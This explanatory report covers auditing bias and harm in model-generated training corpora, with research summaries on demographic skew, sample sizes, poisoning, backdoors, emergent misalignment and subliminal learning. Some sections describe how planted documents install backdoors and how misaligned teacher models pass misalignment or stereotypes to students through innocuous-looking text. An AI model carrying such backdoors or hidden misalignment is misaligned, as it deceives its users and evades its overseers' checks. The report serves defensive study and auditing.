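In one story from Claude 2.0, John patiently tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico. A reader might find this odd, but the tone is kind throughout. Maria was the struggling student in 18 per cent of the roughly 75,000 stories about star and struggling students. Someone who read 100 of these at random would have seen her in that role about 18 times, and might well have noticed the pattern without counting.

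### Newer models

Developers have since changed how their models portray people, though not always towards greater variety. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, then compared the profiles with official labour statistics. Averaged over occupations and models, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers nine points too low, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high.

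Within an occupation, the models often repeated one type of person. In the median occupation, every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral had the same gender. Gemini varied more, but 99.9 per cent of its housekeepers were Hispanic. Some of the repetition went against stereotypes. Women made up 85 per cent of Gemini's software developers, compared with 20 per cent of real software developers in the statistics.

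A model that makes every engineer a woman and every electrician a man could look gender-balanced in total, even though its texts show no variety within either job. This matters for bulk generation because a model asked the same question 10,000 times may describe nearly the same person each time.

Later models show a similar reversal of old stereotypes. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked each of six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to create an American chief executive 30 times. Between 77 and 100 per cent of the characters were women.

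In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to continue a story about a talking animal, such as a bear, cat or pig, whose gender the prompt did not specify. They also had survey results from 1,327 people who continued almost the same story.

| How the story refers to the animal | Models, 23,800 stories | People, 1,327 stories |
|---|---|---|
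| "He" | 40.6% | 39.9% |
| "She" | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| Neutral pronoun, or only the animal's name | 57.2% | 46.7% |

The models used "he" about as often as people did, but "she" only a sixth as often. Finkley and colleagues chose animals because they expected developers to have corrected stories about doctors and flight attendants but not about bears. The results for chief executives and animals fit that idea, though they come from different models and prompts. If the idea is right, an auditor who tests only well-known stereotypes will be testing cases that developers have already corrected.

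The largest recent audit looks at how models judge text. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, wrote sentences that contain enough information to settle a question, such as whether a government's promises are credible. They then changed only the name of the country, company or politician. The right answer stays the same, so any change in the model's answer comes from the name. The bias score for a name in a given sentence is:

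bias = (score with this name − average score over all names) / (standard deviation over all names)

The researchers tested 16 models with downloadable weights on 12 tasks in English, Russian and Chinese, which gave 1.9 billion data points. The average score was 0.277 for Western countries and −0.053 for countries of the Global South. Sweden scored highest at 0.62 and North Korea lowest at −1.26. Asking in Russian or Chinese made the scores smaller, and instruction tuning reduced the bias, but neither reversed the pattern.

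Elbouanani and colleagues tested only classification and warn against applying their results directly to open-ended writing. But a judge model also classifies texts when it screens a corpus. A judge with these biases might keep a story about Sweden and reject the same story about Syria, which would add bias to the corpus.

### How many texts a comparison needs

Large differences are easy to find by counting. In the invented company stories, 100 texts would include about 25 female managers and 85 female assistants. The 30 chief executives per model were also enough for a rough answer, because a model that chose women half the time would rarely produce more than about 20 women in 30 tries, and the lowest result was 23.

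Smaller differences need far more texts. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether stories about two groups mention crime equally often. The usual formula for the number of texts needed from each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of the two groups' stories that mention crime. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the groups are the same. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference when it exists (80 per cent power). For shares of 10 and 12 per cent, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800.

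| True shares | Texts needed per group | Random texts needed if each group is in 1% of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20,000 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 68,000 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 380,000 |
| 10% and 11% | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1% and 1.2% | 43,000 | 4.3 million |

An auditor can avoid most of the reading in the last column by using a program to find the texts that mention each group. A small corpus, though, may not contain enough of these texts. GenericsKB has an average of about 90 statements per group, which is enough to distinguish a rate of 10 per cent from one of about 26 per cent, but not from one of 12 per cent.

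Comparing many groups also produces false positives. With 329 groups there are 53,956 possible pairs, and even if all the groups were treated identically, about 2,700 pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Van der Linden and colleagues used a standard correction that makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

A classifier that labels the whole corpus removes the sampling problem, but its own errors can look like bias. If it wrongly labels 3 per cent of harmless stories about one group as containing crime, and 1 per cent of those about another, it would create a gap of about two percentage points even when crime is equally common in stories about both groups. Manually checking a few hundred texts from each group would not reliably reveal such a small difference in error rates.

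With enough data, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of a difference is what matters in a large audit. For example, Elbouanani and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between older and newer Qwen models that was only about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

### Characters without names

The characters in ATOMIC10x are anonymous, so an auditor often has no groups to compare. Much of the bias that Mehrabi and colleagues found in ConceptNet could not appear there in the same form.

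Some events indicate a person's group even without a label. If X goes to a mosque or cleans hotel rooms, readers will draw conclusions about X, and a model trained on the corpus will learn similar associations. An auditor can still compare the inferences the corpus supports about someone who goes to a mosque with those it supports about someone who goes to church.

Traits linked to gender can also remain in stories after names are removed. Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, took 5,697 stories by GPT-2 in which the main character was clearly male or female, and replaced all names and mentions of characters with placeholders. They then used COMeT, a commonsense model, to infer the main character's traits, feelings and desires. The inferences linked men more with intellect and women more with appearance. A classifier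 given only these inferences identified the character's gender correctly 68.15 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a simpler classifier given the words of single anonymised sentences.

The gap between 57 and 68 per cent is less impressive than it seems. Men were the main characters in 63.5 per cent of the stories, so if the test set had the same mix, always guessing "male" would have been right almost as often as the better classifier. COMeT may also have added some bias of its own to the inferences, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The study suggests that some gendered content survives anonymisation, but not that much of it does.

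Anonymizing the people in a corpus doesn't change whose everyday life it describes. Bhatia and Shwartz (2023) argue in *GD-COMET* that COMeT and later models of its kind, including the one trained on ATOMIC10x, treat common sense as the same everywhere. The version of COMeT they tested was trained on inferences by North American crowd workers. Given an input in which X eats a Dutch baby, a kind of pancake, it interpreted the phrase literally.

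The researchers trained a second version of COMeT, first on 770,000 statements about food, clothing and customs around the world and then on the usual data. Ten graduate students, two from each of five countries, rated how well the inferences fitted their own culture on a scale from 0 to 3. The average rose from 2.32 to 2.62 for India and from 1.93 to 2.13 for South Korea. The panel was tiny and the original COMeT did not do badly, but the improvement suggests that the original's inferences about the anonymous X reflected a fairly American life. Such inferences, about weddings or breakfast for example, can be wrong for most of the world even when they are polite.

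An auditor with access to the generator behind ATOMIC10x could also test whether the ordinary names in its prompts affected the inferences. The auditor would swap names much as Elbouanani and colleagues swapped countries, giving the model the same events with women's names and with men's and comparing the inferences. Detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 12 per cent would take about 7,700 inferences. At the original cost of ATOMIC10x, generating them would come to about $4, and having people read them once to about $160.

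### Which distribution counts as unbiased

To say that a group appears too rarely, an auditor has to decide how often it should appear. Shieh and colleagues compared their characters with the US population, while van der Linden and colleagues compared theirs with the workforce. Yu and colleagues' varied prompts gave every continent about the same share, regardless of population. Mehrabi and colleagues measured disparity as variance, which is zero only if every group has the same number of statements. By that standard, a fair collection would contain as many statements about each minor profession as about women.

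Zheng and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. Women make up 33.0 per cent of American chief executives and 49.8 per cent of the population, while an equal split between two gender categories would give them 50.0 per cent. A corpus in which a third of the chief executives are women would match the real share of chief executives but fall 17 points short of the population share. Someone could also argue that fiction need not match any of these figures.

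For fictional characters in a named country, Zheng and colleagues favour comparing the characters with the country's population rather than its workforce. Workforce figures partly reflect discrimination and unequal access to training, and a writer who invents a chief executive isn't sampling from real ones. They would accept workforce figures if the aim were to simulate the workforce. They object to giving every group an equal share because the result depends on how people define the groups. If Christians, Muslims and people of no religion each get a third, splitting Christians into Catholics and Protestants raises the Christian share to half.

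People can accept their argument and still disagree over what a corpus is for. A commonsense collection is supposed to describe the world as it is, so reflecting workforce figures seems more suitable there than in a book of bedtime stories. But a model trained on text that reflects those figures accurately may still treat any particular chief executive as a man.

To test whether the choice of reference matters, Zheng and colleagues scored 51,840 outputs, half of them from prompts that required the model to state each character's race, religion and sexual orientation. For that half, they measured how far the distribution of each characteristic was from a reference, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The six models' average scores ranged from 0.508 to 0.606 against the population and from 0.462 to 0.558 against equal shares. Switching the reference changed the score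 for a typical combination of country, role and characteristic by about 0.3, but the averages are close because increases and decreases partly cancel out.

Some comparisons largely avoid the dispute because they need no outside figures. The subordination ratio compares the roles a group gets within the same corpus, and a name-swapping test compares a model's answers with each other. Both still assume that equal treatment is right, and someone could object that recent immigrants do sometimes struggle at school. But no plausible school has 37 struggling students named Maria for every star student with that name. The reference matters most when the difference is modest, such as when 40 per cent of the chief executives in a corpus are women.

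Publishers can at least report the counts and let users choose what to compare them with. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that a corpus of a million invented shoppers is 44.2 per cent male, 52.9 per cent female and 2.9 per cent non-binary. It calls these shares "model-shaped", warns that they do not represent the population, and recommends a bias audit before anyone uses the corpus to draw conclusions about real people. Counts by role and trait would be more useful, since the overall split in the invented company stories was also close to even.

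## Whether harmful text left in a corpus affects models trained on it

Someone who follows a generated cooking guide's advice to leave rice out overnight may fall ill, whether one guide in ten gives that advice or one in a million. The harm rate determines how many readers see a harmful text, not how badly it affects each of them. But a model trained on the corpus learns from all the texts together, so a few harmful ones among millions may have almost no effect on it, as people who defend small spot checks assume. Researchers can test this by training models on corpora that contain different amounts of harmful text.

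### Cleaning a corpus before training

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had Qwen2.5-3B politely rewrite each text in a collection of hate speech while keeping its meaning, then trained models on the result. During rewriting, a program lowered the scores of tokens that a smaller model, trained on the original hate speech, was likely to produce. The program produced several versions of each text and kept the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

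The researchers then trained four older models further on the rewritten texts and had each model continue statements from ToxiGen 25 times each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, for the kinds of abuse the hate speech collection covered. A higher perplexity suggests less fluent writing. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | At least one toxic text in 25: before | After | Perplexity: before | After | MMLU: before | After |
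|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 18% | 17.5 | 21.5 | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 16% | 7.5 | 18.4 | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 79% | 16% | 16.7 | 22.9 | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 59% | 13% | 10.7 | 25.0 | 39.3% | 35.1% |

The abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting figure as 42 per cent, but that is the score of a rival method. If every prompt carried the same risk, the fall from 54 to 18 per cent would mean that toxic texts dropped from about three in 100 to about 0.8 in 100. The models also wrote more repetitively. For GPT2-XL, the number of different word pairs relative to text length halved.

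These figures don't show how much harm the original hate speech would have done, because Shao and colleagues compared the four retrained models with untouched versions, not with versions trained on the original texts. They also used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewrites and to score the trained models. This can hide the classifier's mistakes, a problem Hartmann and colleagues warned about with Perspective.

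One of their side experiments is better evidence that the content of the texts matters. GPT2-XL produced toxic text for 48 per cent of prompts when trained on texts that Qwen had rewritten without the help of the hateful model, and for 26 per cent when Qwen had that help. Both sets of rewrites were equally close in meaning to the originals.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied safety measures to a model with 1.7 billion parameters from the start of its training. They reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. They combined filtering with other measures, such as rewriting harmful pages to explain the danger, adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and tagging unsafe passages. The result therefore supports preparing the data carefully, but doesn't show what deleting harmful texts achieves by itself.

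Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters those reports described. The filters removed harmful documents, but they also made groups that are vulnerable to discrimination even more under-represented.

### How much toxic text it takes

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues directly varied the share of toxic text in the training data. They kept the amount of filtered web text fixed at 20 billion tokens and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0 to 25 per cent of the data, in steps of five percentage points. At each level, they trained two models with about a billion parameters each to reduce the effect of chance.

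The models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose, up to a share of 20 per cent. But after the researchers applied methods for reducing toxicity, the models trained on some 4chan posts were often less toxic than those trained on none. The table gives average toxicity scores from Perspective on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen prompts: no 4chan | 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: no 4chan | 10% 4chan |
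|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Further training on instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Further training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak activation steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The researchers argue that a model which has seen little abuse mixes up its internal representation of toxicity with those of other ideas. Seeing more abuse makes the representation more distinct, so toxicity is easier to suppress without damaging the rest of the model. In support, they show that simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from a model's internal activity when it had been trained with 4chan posts. Steering benefited most when these posts made up about 10 per cent of the training data.

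This is a serious argument against removing every offensive text from a pretraining corpus, and it fits Goldberg's point that a model trained without slurs cannot recognise abuse. But the benefit depends on someone treating the model afterwards to reduce its toxicity. A team that trains a small commonsense model on a generated corpus and skips that step would get the extra toxicity without the benefit.

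The smallest amount of 4chan text that Li and colleagues tested was 5 per cent. That is slightly more than the 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of pages in large web collections that Mendu and colleagues estimate are toxic, and 500 times the one in 10,000 that a publisher of generated text might hope for. Li and colleagues' curve therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the amounts that remain after reasonable screening.

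### A comparison from image generation

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) studied smaller amounts of unsafe content, using images, in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same text-to-image model on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images, such as those showing violence or nudity. They then tested each trained model with 9,000 prompts meant to provoke unsafe images and 1,000 safe prompts.

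| Unsafe share of training images | Images in total | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs, provocative prompts | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 0 | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 96,000 | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 412,000 | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 829,000 | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 12,100 | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 96,000 | 29.0% | 1.5% |

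On provocative prompts, raising the share of unsafe images in the training data from zero to 1.2 per cent added 4.5 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 9.6 per cent added only one point. On safe prompts, the amount of unsafe training data made no measurable difference.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images had a larger effect among a million images than among eight million. The researchers limit this conclusion to models trained for the same number of steps.

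Even when the researchers trained the model only on images that four classifiers all rated safe, 13.6 per cent of its outputs were unsafe. They suggest that the model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe scene. Similarly, a commonsense model that Mehrabi and colleagues retrained on filtered statements still produced biased ones. Later training can also undo some of the benefit of filtering. After Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model further on a small set of entirely safe images, its rate of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent.

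If harmful text affected models as unsafe images do, a small amount left in a corpus would matter little. Assuming the effect is proportional at low doses, one unsafe item in 10,000 would add about 0.04 percentage points, far too little for a test of this size to detect. But a model may learn to be condescending in a different way from how it learns what nudity looks like, so the image result may not apply to text.

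### Rare texts that all push in one direction

That estimate could be badly wrong if the harmful texts resemble each other. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures the effect of planting comments that favour one of two rivals in the pages used to train a model. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred that rival 55.3 per cent of the time when its training data was clean.

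| Planted share of training tokens | Rise in preference, pretrained | Rise after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |

One token in 10,000 was enough to move the pretrained model by nearly ten points. Larger models lost more of the effect during instruction tuning. The smallest kept about 40 per cent, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent.

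In another experiment, the share of planted documents hardly mattered. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added documents that taught models a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. They found that 250 such documents had a similar effect on models trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In a corpus the size of FinePhrase, 250 texts would be one in every 5.4 million.

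This seems to contradict the image study, in which the share mattered more than the number. A likely reason is that the planted documents all trained the model to give the same unusual response, and nothing in the clean text trained it to give a different one. The effect of an ordinary insult, however, can be weakened by millions of polite sentences about the same people.

Harmful text that enters a generated corpus by accident is usually scattered, so the image study may be the better guide to its effects. But generators also repeat themselves. If a model wrote the same false claim about a medicine in several hundred texts, and the corpus said little else about that medicine, a model trained on it could well learn the claim. A harm rate doesn't show this repetition, since one in 10,000 could mean 600 unrelated insults or 600 copies of one falsehood.

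A classifier's ranking of texts by harmfulness may not match their effect on training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) is about emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model give hostile or dangerous answers on other subjects. Removing the fifth of the examples that a safety classifier, WildGuard, rated most harmful did not significantly change how often this happened. The researchers also calculated separately how much each example had influenced the model. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate of such answers to about 40 per cent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent.

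### Subliminal learning

A corpus can also change a model even when none of its text looks harmful. Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which Gisler, He and Qiu summarise in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Cloud's team told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A filter removed anything that referred to the trait. The team trained a second copy, the student, on the remaining numbers without telling it anything about owls. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

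The same method worked with computer code and step-by-step answers to mathematics problems. Teacher models that the researchers had trained to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student models starting from the same weights. In that case, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to make it more like the teacher, even in ways unrelated to that output. The effect generally disappeared when they used a teacher and a student built on different models.

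Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases, which are much closer to FinePhrase's rewritten web pages. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a second judge agreed with about 98 per cent of the first judge's acceptances. A student trained on 10,000 paraphrases from a teacher with a preference for dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles but under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and for owls it could have been due to chance.

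The effect persisted even when the texts expressed the opposite opinion. The teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences that called them vicious or ugly, and the student's preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points. Paraphrases of the same sentences by a neutral teacher made no significant difference, so frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain the result.

A teacher model's bias can pass to a student partly through how often the teacher uses each number. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted these frequencies for a biased teacher and drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. Small Pythia students trained on the random sequences acquired between 40 and 92 per cent of the original effect, and students from another model family, OLMo, acquired between 5 and 36 per cent. No reader could find a preference for elephants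 in one such sequence, because it appears only as a slight shift in frequencies across thousands of them.

### When the effect weakens or vanishes

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of further training that leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In their tests on two open models, the effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

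The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model, based on Qwen, named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training. With no system prompt, this fell to 12.9 per cent, not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent.

Tang and colleagues disagree in part. They found the effect in a 160-million-parameter model even when they trained all its weights, and also between different models, though it was usually much weaker there. In the table, a training run is a success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did.

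| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Typical rise in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Larger models have given mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models with about seven billion parameters, in either direction. Hidden transfer therefore seems to be a real concern when a model learns from text written by a version of itself, and a smaller and less certain one otherwise. Companies that train each new model on text from the previous one have more reason to worry. West and colleagues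 trained a smaller model than the GPT-3 models that wrote ATOMIC10x, so any hidden transfer would probably have been weak.

### Bias in innocuous stories

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (August 2026), Cho, Kim and colleagues tested whether harmless-looking text could carry social stereotypes. They produced stories and computer code meant to carry one of five stereotypes, such as that Muslims are dangerous. A keyword filter and a judge model removed every text that mentioned the stereotyped group or hinted at it. The researchers then trained other models on the remaining texts, using at most 3,700 when the texts were stories.

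The researchers measured bias with unanswerable questions, much as the study of personality traits did, on a scale of up to 100. After training on the stories, scores rose by an average of 25.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.5 for Mistral 7B and 16.4 for OLMo 2 7B. Training on code had a smaller effect, 7.9 points on average. These figures come from the point in training when each bias was strongest, which makes the method look more effective. At a fixed point in training, Llama's average increase from stories was 21.6 points.

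At that fixed point, Llama's bias against Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while its average bias against other religious groups fell by three. Bias also increased in ordinary writing. A judge model rated 18.8 per cent of Llama's answers about poor people as biased before the training and about 80 per cent after it. Scores on general tests of science, mathematics and coding hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the increase in bias.

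Mathematics problems carried no meaningful bias, perhaps because there are few ways to write a correct solution. Text written by a model other than the one being trained was much less effective at transmitting bias, and for OLMo it slightly reduced bias on average. Attempts to implant the opposite of a stereotype had only a small effect, which suggests that training amplifies a model's existing associations more easily than it creates new ones.

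Training on stories that an ordinary model wrote without any attempt to implant bias moved the average score by only 0.9 points, which is the most reassuring result for publishers. The study therefore shows the effect of implanting bias deliberately, for a few stereotypes and in models of up to 32 billion parameters. It gives no reason to think that an ordinary corpus such as FinePhrase carries hidden stereotypes as strong as the implanted ones.

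### Testing the trained model

Neither a toxicity classifier nor a human reader would have found the problem in Cho and colleagues' stories, whether the reader checked 100 texts or a million. People who want to know whether a training corpus is safe also have to train a model on it and test that model.

The simplest way to test whether a corpus affects models trained on it is to train two copies of the same model, one on the corpus and the other on a similar amount of text from a trusted source, and ask both the same questions. Without the second copy, an auditor can't tell which changes the corpus caused, because any further training can change a model's behaviour. The most demanding version of the test uses copies of the model that wrote the corpus, because hidden transfer of traits through text is strongest when the same model wrote the text and is trained on it.

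A test's results depend on its prompts as much as on the model's training. The image models looked equally safe on ordinary prompts however many unsafe images they had been trained on, so the test needs provocative prompts too. It should also include the system prompt used in training, because Nief and colleagues' student model would have looked almost normal without it. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on sets of 970 examples, and the share that showed cheating under a particular system prompt ranged from none to all. With no system prompt, the rate of misaligned answers averaged between 3 and 5 per cent whatever the share of cheating examples, so a test without the system prompt could not have told the sets apart.

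An auditor would need about 3,800 outputs from each copy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in toxic outputs from 2 to 3 per cent. Training results also vary by chance, so a reliable comparison needs several training runs of each.

Some newer methods test for hidden traits more directly. Cho and colleagues measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to the texts in a corpus when they followed a statement of the suspected stereotype, compared with 20 neutral statements of the same form. This flagged 15 of 24 biased sets and none of 12 neutral ones, though 12 sets are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 22 per cent. The method flagged only one of the six gender-biased sets, and it works only if the auditor already suspects the right stereotype.

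*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) avoids that last problem by searching for the instruction that best accounts for a set of texts. The method detected data that researchers had selected to make models flattering or misaligned, and almost always returned a bland instruction for random data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the change in a model's weights, without using the training data.

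A publisher can't test every model that others might train on its corpus. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that generated the text for unwanted traits and keeping a record of where the text came from. Publishers can do both before releasing the corpus, and later users can check the record to see whether the text came from a model in the same family as the one they plan to train.
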